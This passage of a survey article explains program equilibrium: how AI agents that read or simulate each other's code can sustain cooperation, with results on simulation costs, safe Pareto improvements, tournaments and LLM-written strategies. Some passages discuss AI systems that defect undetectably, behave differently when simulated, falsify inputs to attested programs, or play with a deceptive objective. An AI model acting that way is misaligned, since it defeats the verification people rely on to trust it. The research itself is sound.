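In the simplest example, each designer chooses a threshold, and their program cooperates if the number it receives is at or below the threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. If both designers choose a threshold of 1, the gap is zero, so the number never exceeds 1 and both programs always cooperate.

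Suppose Row lowers the threshold to 1 − *d*, where *d* is at most one half. The gap is now *d*, so Row's program cooperates with probability 1 − 2*d* and Column's with probability 1 − *d*. With the payoffs used here, Row expects

1 + 3(1 − *d*) − (1 − 2*d*) = 3 − *d*,

which is less than 3. Row gains a point whenever Row's program defects, but loses three whenever Column's does. The number says nothing about how either program works, but it changes when Row deviates, and that is enough to support cooperation.

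The researchers also prove a folk theorem. Any outcome that gives each player at least their minimax payoff is an equilibrium under some measure of difference. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the measure in the proof only checks whether both players submitted the intended programs, which amounts to a copy test carried out by someone other than the players.

Their uniqueness theorem is more useful because it rules out the lopsided deals that full code reading allows. It applies to symmetric games in which each player's payoff is the sum of separate contributions from the two players' actions, as in this Prisoner's Dilemma. The measure must treat both players alike, be lowest for exact copies, and provide little information when it is high. Under these conditions, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff.

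The researchers tested whether neural networks could learn this in a Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating is itself a complicated task. Each player gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −5 for mutual defection. They first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random networks, then trained two such networks against each other. In 26 of 28 runs the networks ended up partly cooperating, and the average payoff over all runs was about −2.77. Networks generally learned to defect without the first stage, and even with it they quickly lost some of their initial cooperation.

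*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) takes the agent's point of view instead of the designer's. It models agents that treat their own change of strategy as evidence that similar agents will make the same change. With zero similarity, the model gives the ordinary Nash equilibria in which everyone plays the same strategy. Exact copies must play whichever shared strategy is best for all of them.

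### Paying to simulate the other player

Sometimes only one side can examine the other, and doing so costs money. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, Alice has $100,000 and considers letting an AI system from a company called Bobble manage it. If the system cooperates, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, Bobble takes $150,000, including all of Alice's savings. Alice expects it to defect, so she declines.

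Bobble then shares enough of the code for Alice to simulate the system for $7,000 and learn what it will do. This creates a new equilibrium in which Bobble's system defects 7 percent of the time, and Alice simulates it with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts it without checking. Simulating saves Alice $100,000 in 7 percent of cases, or $7,000 on average, which is exactly what it costs. Bobble gets $25,000 by cooperating and expects the same from defecting, since a defection succeeds only one time in six. Alice expects to gain $16,250.

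If simulation becomes cheaper, Alice still simulates with probability 5/6, because that is what keeps Bobble indifferent, but Bobble's system defects less often. If simulation cost $1,000, the system would defect only 1 percent of the time. The old equilibrium, in which Alice walks away, still exists as long as simulation costs something.

Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version for games in which lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle, meaning that both players would do better than in any equilibrium without simulation if that player could commit to an action. If simulating reduces the simulating player's payoff by a small enough amount, there is an equilibrium that is better for both than any equilibrium without simulation. The theorem also requires that whenever the simulating player has several equally good responses, the simulated player is indifferent between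 them.

Simulation can hurt both players when cooperation depends on secrecy. In another example, two people could start a successful business, but one of them must then protect the profits with a password. If the other can easily simulate the choice of password, they can steal the money, so the two never start the business.

The model assumes that simulation is perfectly accurate and that the AI system cannot tell a simulation from the real interaction. The researchers expect the second assumption to become harder to satisfy as AI agents become more capable.

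### Disclosing private information

Full transparency can expose more than a player's strategy. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries on the verge of war over territory. Country 1 offers a split without knowing whether Country 2's army is strong. If Country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely, it offers too little, and a strong Country 2 fights. Country 2 could admit inspectors to prove its strength, but they would also discover a weak point that Country 1 could attack.

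DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this with commitments that cover disclosure as well as action. Country 2's device reveals the information only if Country 1's device is committed to using it for a settlement and not for an attack. They prove that such devices can support any feasible payoffs, including all the efficient ones, that give each player at least what that player could secure if the others punished them without revealing their own private information. The result requires that players cannot fake what they disclose and that they share a source of random numbers.

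The devices in this proof have to match exactly, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also extend Oesterheld's simulation-based program to private information. The result is only an approximate equilibrium. If, 1 percent of the time, the program cooperates without checking, a player can gain up to about 2 percent of the game's highest payoff by deviating.

Transparency also creates a practical problem, because anyone who reads a program's source code may find the private information in it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping that information in a separate module from the strategy. Another option is to put copies of both agents in a secure box, where they can read each other's full code but report only what the commitments allow. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe all this as an ideal standard that neither human institutions nor AI systems could meet at the time of writing.

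### Neural networks that nobody can read

One objection to code reading is that a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can be public without anyone understanding them. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained networks could recognize each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues add that if two networks read each other, at least one must take an input at least as large as itself, whereas successful models are usually far larger than their inputs. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also warns that revealing a model's source code may be impractical.

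The theorem on undetectable deviations makes the objection more precise. Column may have every parameter of Row's network and be unable to distinguish it from one that defects in this game. In that case, Row can swap in the defecting network and get 4.

Inspecting weights can still make commitment possible, even when a network is opaque. Opacity mainly rules out proof-based cooperation. A copy test works, but only between identical networks, and simulation works as long as the network doesn't behave differently when simulated.

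A designer could also have the network delegate the decision to a short program that others can read, such as FairBot. DiGiovanni and Clifton's modules come close to this, because they expose the code that governs the strategy and keep the rest private. Designers may have good reason to offer this transparency. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) notes that a player who wants to be trusted might make their robot easier to understand, or even help pay for the simulation.

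This only works if the short program controls what happens. If a network manages a charitable fund and can also move the money through another account, putting a readable program in charge of the main account doesn't commit the network to anything. Attestation therefore has to cover every way the system can act. The short program also needs accurate information about the game and the other player's code, and a network that supplies this information could falsify it.

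The action must also be simple. A few lines of code can send $10,000 to a climate charity. They can instruct the network to do high-quality work, but the network can still do it badly.

Finally, both players have to delegate. If Row submits FairBot and Column submits a large neural network, FairBot will probably find no proof of cooperation and will defect. Row still gets at least 1, so delegating is safe for Row in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but Row gains nothing by delegating alone. In other games a binding program can be more dangerous. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that commitments by AI systems can leave people with no recourse when the stakes are high, but a designer who can still stop the program has not fully committed to it.

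## Whether agents reach the cooperative equilibrium

When both players delegate to programs that can read each other's code, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the program game, but so is mutual defection. If Column's program always defects, Row can earn at most 1, and a program that always defects earns that. Tennenholtz's folk theorem also allows many lopsided outcomes, and it does not show which outcome to expect.

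In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is a fairly mild problem. A designer who fears defection can safely submit FairBot, which does as well as a defecting program against defectors and better against another FairBot. A defecting program does better than FairBot mainly against programs that cooperate with anyone, which careful designers are unlikely to submit. The problem is harder when both players want to cooperate but disagree about the terms.

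### Incompatible commitments

Chicken is the standard example. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses a version in which each driver can dare or swerve. Each driver gets −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5.

Suppose each designer considers two programs. The stubborn program always dares. The flexible program reads the other's code, dares if it finds a program that will always swerve, and otherwise swerves. Two stubborn programs crash and get −9 each. Two flexible programs get 3 each. When a stubborn program meets a flexible one, the stubborn one gets 5 and the flexible one gets 1. These are the payoffs of Chicken. Code reading lets a flexible program avoid a crash, but the designers are still playing Chicken when they choose their programs, because neither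 sees the other's choice.

Threats don't determine which outcome the players reach either. A program that swerves against an exact copy of itself and dares against everything else supports the even outcome, since a designer who submits anything different gets at most 1. But a similar program can enforce the outcome where Row gets 5 and Column gets 1, and another can enforce the reverse. If Row's designer submits the first and Column's designer submits the second, neither program faces the opponent it requires, so both dare and each player gets −9.

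The designers could try to agree in advance, for example to toss a coin over who swerves. Each would then expect 3 points on average. As Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out, a player who expects the other to swerve anyway would give up 2 points by agreeing. Players also have a reason to exaggerate their confidence that the other will swerve, to get better terms.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) looked for changes that would be Pareto improvements no matter how the players would have played the original game. They call such a change safe because it doesn't depend on predicting that play.

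In the main example, two countries both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each country has a commission decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. Raising an army is better whatever the other country does, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. If both commissions make armed demands, the countries fight a devastating war. Neither government knows how likely such a war is.

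The governments can forbid both commissions to raise an army and tell them to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. The commissions then face the same strategic problem as before, so they should make the same demands. But if both demand the desert, no war follows. In every other case, each country does at least as well as it would have done under the original instructions.

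Each government has to make its instructions conditional on the other's, since otherwise one country could raise an army and invade. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that program equilibria can do this, with each program following the new instructions if the other does too and otherwise falling back on something else.

The guarantee depends on two assumptions. The first is that the commissions never choose an action that is worse than some alternative whatever the other side does, and that removing such actions doesn't change how they play. The second is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider both assumptions very weak, but the guarantee depends heavily on the second. If a commission realizes that a clash is now harmless, it may demand the desert where it would once have held back.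 The other country could then lose a desert it would otherwise have won.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example with numbers. They add a third action to Chicken, in which Player 2 concedes. Player 1 then gets 8 and Player 2 gets 0. Player 2 always does better by swerving, so conceding shouldn't affect how anyone plays. But its total of 8 is higher than the 6 available elsewhere, and players who can commit to payments can share the difference. Each player privately writes down "dare" or "swerve", and binding commitments determine what happens next:

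| What the players write | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What they have committed to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "dare" | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Player 1 "dare", Player 2 "swerve" | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays 3 |
| Player 1 "swerve", Player 2 "dare" | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays 5 |
| Both "swerve" | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays 4 |

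Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have the same reasons to write "dare" or "swerve" as they previously had to dare or swerve. Nobody gets less than before in any row. A player who was sure of getting 5 still gets 5, so that player has no reason to refuse, though they would have had reason to refuse the coin toss.

The crash remains possible because the outcome where both players write "dare" has to stay proportionally as bad as it was. If the players replaced that outcome with something pleasant, each would have less reason to swerve, and the new game would no longer resemble the old one. The two governments avoid this problem because their commissions act on the payoffs they are instructed to use instead of the real ones.

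Without the option to concede, the players' payoffs total 6 in every outcome except the crash, so payments between them leave no surplus to share. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore add an outsider. The players commit to always swerve, to pay each other so that each ends up with the original payoff, and to give the outsider 24 points if both write "dare". An outsider who thinks each player will write "dare" one time in six would pay up to 24/36, or two thirds of a point, for this promise. Each player gets a third of a point in advance, whatever happens later.

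In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) build the improvement into the programs. Each program works out what the two default programs would have done. If the result is wasteful, such as a crash, and both programs can renegotiate, they move to an outcome that is better for both. This comparison takes the default programs as given, so it leaves out the possibility that designers would choose more aggressive defaults once a crash does less harm.

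Agreeing on a safe improvement can itself require bargaining, because a game may have several and the players may prefer different ones. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine actions per player. Allowing payments greatly increased the number of games with a safe improvement but tended to make choosing one harder, because payments can move gains from one player to the other. If the players fail to agree, they play the original game, with its risk of a crash.

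### A tournament and two kinds of learner

In 2013, a member of the online forum LessWrong ran a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma tournament for programs that could read each other's code. The announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, included a sample entry that cooperated only if the other program would cooperate with a program that always cooperates. This test ends quickly, since the always-cooperating program doesn't simulate anything. But an opponent can easily exploit the test by cooperating with the always-cooperating program and defecting against the sample entry.

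The 2013 tournament drew 21 entries, some of them intricate. The top three ignored the other program's code and acted randomly, and the winner leaned toward defecting. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, takes this as evidence that attempts at code analysis failed badly. With so few entries, the ranking depended heavily on who entered, but it shows that access to the code was not enough for these programmers to find the cooperative equilibrium. The organizers of a second tournament in 2014 gave entrants a safe built-in way to simulate an opponent.

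*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2020) replaced the programmers with learning agents. Each agent had to learn four probabilities: how often to predict the other agent's action before choosing, and how often to cooperate after predicting cooperation, after predicting defection, or without predicting. Each agent had to act without predicting at least once in a thousand times on average, which stops the chain of predictions as in Oesterheld's simulation-based program. The agents played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with ten times the payoffs used here and adjusted their probabilities after each game.

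The result depended on how the agents learned. Naive learners, which adjusted as if the other agent would stay the same, ended up always defecting. Other agents used the algorithm LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which also accounts for how a change will affect the other agent's next adjustment. After 1,000 adjustments, the higher-scoring agent in each pair averaged 29.2 points and the other 28.7, close to the 30 for full cooperation.

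Naive learners failed to sustain cooperation even when Hutter started them close to the simulation-based program. Against a program that is almost but not exactly like that one, cooperating unconditionally does slightly better than copying the partner's predicted move, because it avoids triggering retaliation. The naive learners therefore drifted toward predicting less often, which gave their partners less reason to cooperate, and cooperation began to decline within a few hundred adjustments. LOLA agents resisted the drift because they took into account that it would invite defection.

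In Chicken, even the more sophisticated learners did much worse. Each agent got 30 if both swerved and −30 if they crashed. If only one swerved, it got 0 and the other got 40. An agent that overestimated by a factor of three how strongly its opponent would adjust could push a more accurate opponent into swerving, and averaged 33 points to the opponent's 9.8. When both agents used a simplified version of the algorithm and expected even stronger adjustment, each counted on the other to swerve, and they crashed. Designers therefore face much the same problem in choosing a learning algorithm for Chicken as in choosing a program for it.

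### Language models that write the programs

Hutter's agents adjusted only a few numbers. Language models can read and write ordinary code, so they allow experiments closer to Tennenholtz's setting. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) ran a series of these experiments in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, with the Cooperative AI Foundation among their funders. Hutter's LOLA agents learned to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite Hutter's paper as showing that transparent learners do not reach cooperative equilibria.

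They began by testing whether models understand strategic code. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, answering 88.0 percent correctly after the researchers removed comments and replaced names that identified the strategy, such as "tit for tat". It still got 84.2 percent right when they scrambled every name in the code. Models generally found programs that use random numbers harder to predict.

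This skill is useful, but program equilibrium also requires a reader to predict what a program does when its opponent defects. Otherwise the reader can't tell whether the program's cooperation is conditional. Tit for tat and a program that always cooperates both pass the test, even though only tit for tat punishes defection.

In the main experiment, Kimi-K2, an open-weight model, wrote programs for two players. Each pairing had ten runs of ten stages. At every stage, the two programs played a game for ten rounds, and each could read the other's code while playing. Before writing its next program, the model saw the opponent's previous code and the results so far. The players had one of three objectives: to maximize their payoff, to do so without deception or exploitation, or to do so using deception where that helped.

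One game was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects. The other was the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid, gaining 1 point for taking a coin of their own color and losing 2 when the opponent takes one. Players of all types generally did best against the cooperative type, but the other two types exploited it only moderately.

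The programs read each other's code, but mostly at the first stage. After that, they relied increasingly on the history of play, while the model adapted between stages. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs also became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which the more successful types spread. In the Coin Game, payoff maximizers took over from every starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative players was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. The researchers call these end points approximate program equilibria, which is generous because the simulation tests stability only against the other two types, not against every program a designer could submit.

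A bigger problem is that the games were repeated. Tit for tat can sustain cooperation over ten rounds without reading the opponent's code, and the fall in code reading suggests that this is roughly what happened. Isolating the effect of transparency would require a game played only once, as in Hutter's study, or a comparison group whose programs can't see the other's code. Newer models have also overtaken both o4-mini and Kimi-K2, so we can't infer much from the 88 percent about how well current models read strategic code.

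Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, present their method as a practical form of program equilibrium in which a language model approximately interprets code. One player's program stays fixed while o4-mini reads it and writes the other player's program, which is meant to do well against it. The model revises its program using error messages and payoffs from test games, and then the players swap roles.

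The programs quickly reached the best equilibrium in all three games tested in which both players always get the same payoff. In one of these games, the players get 11 each at the best equilibrium and 7 each at another, but lose 30 each if one aims for the first and the other for the second. Results were unstable in a harder task, where two agents had to collect food together on a grid. Average performance fell in the later steps, and the algorithm returned the best pair of programs it had found.

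The study bears on equilibrium selection, but only in the easy case where everyone prefers the same equilibrium. It doesn't test program equilibrium proper. The model reads the opponent's code while writing its own program, but the finished program doesn't receive that code as an input, so it can't respond if the opponent submits something else. And since the players' interests coincide, neither has any reason to break a promise.

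### Strategies written in prose

Glass replaces code with short texts that anyone can read. In its Open-Strategy Dictator Game, one player, the dictator, either shares 60 units equally or takes them all. A language model reads both players' texts and decides which action the dictator's strategy implies. Each unit matters less to a player who already has many, so sharing produces more total value. When two strategies meet once in each role, their combined payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 6.87 if both share and 4.11 if both take. If only one takes, the taker gets 7.55 and the other gets 3.43.

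The tournament had nine strategies, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 decided all 81 combinations of dictator and recipient. The winner, Mirror, shares with a recipient if and only if that recipient would share with it. The strategy that always shares came eighth, and the one that always takes came last. Two newer models each matched more than 96 percent of the decisions.

Mirror's success depends on the model that interprets it. When two Mirrors meet, sharing and taking are both consistent with their rule, and unlike FairBot and the simulation-based program, Mirror has no step that selects between them. The model chose sharing because it interpreted the strategy as cooperative in spirit. With the same two texts, a model with a different disposition could have both Mirrors take.

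Two strategies in the tournament both support cooperation and punish defectors, yet they take from each other because they differ in how they treat players who always share. Cooperation Coalition takes from defectors and from anyone who is generous to them, which includes players who always share. Chivalry treats each recipient as that recipient would treat someone who always shares, so it takes from Cooperation Coalition. Chivalry is generous to players who always share, and Cooperation Coalition punishes it for that.

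When Glass modeled a population under strong selection, about 80 percent of 2,000 random starting mixes led to a group that included Cooperation Coalition and in which unconditional sharers died out. The rest led to a group in which Chivalry protected unconditional sharers. Cooperation was almost complete in both groups. A population in which everyone always takes is still a Nash equilibrium, although Glass argues that nobody who is at all unsure about the other entrants would choose that strategy.

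Of the three language-model studies, this one comes closest to program equilibrium, because each decision is made once and depends on the other side's actual text. However, a third party interprets that text and fills in what it leaves open, whereas a program's code determines what it does. Any conclusion about which strategies are worth choosing also applies only to the nine in the tournament, because for any strategy, someone could write another that recognizes it and treats it badly.

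The language model also judged the game rather than playing it. Glass points to CoopEval, a 2026 benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues in which models did play social dilemmas, with repetition, reputation, mediators or contracts to support cooperation. Models that reasoned better defected more readily in one-shot games. Glass suggests adding published strategies to the benchmark, and expects that models which defect when they can't read an opponent's strategy would cooperate conditionally if they could.
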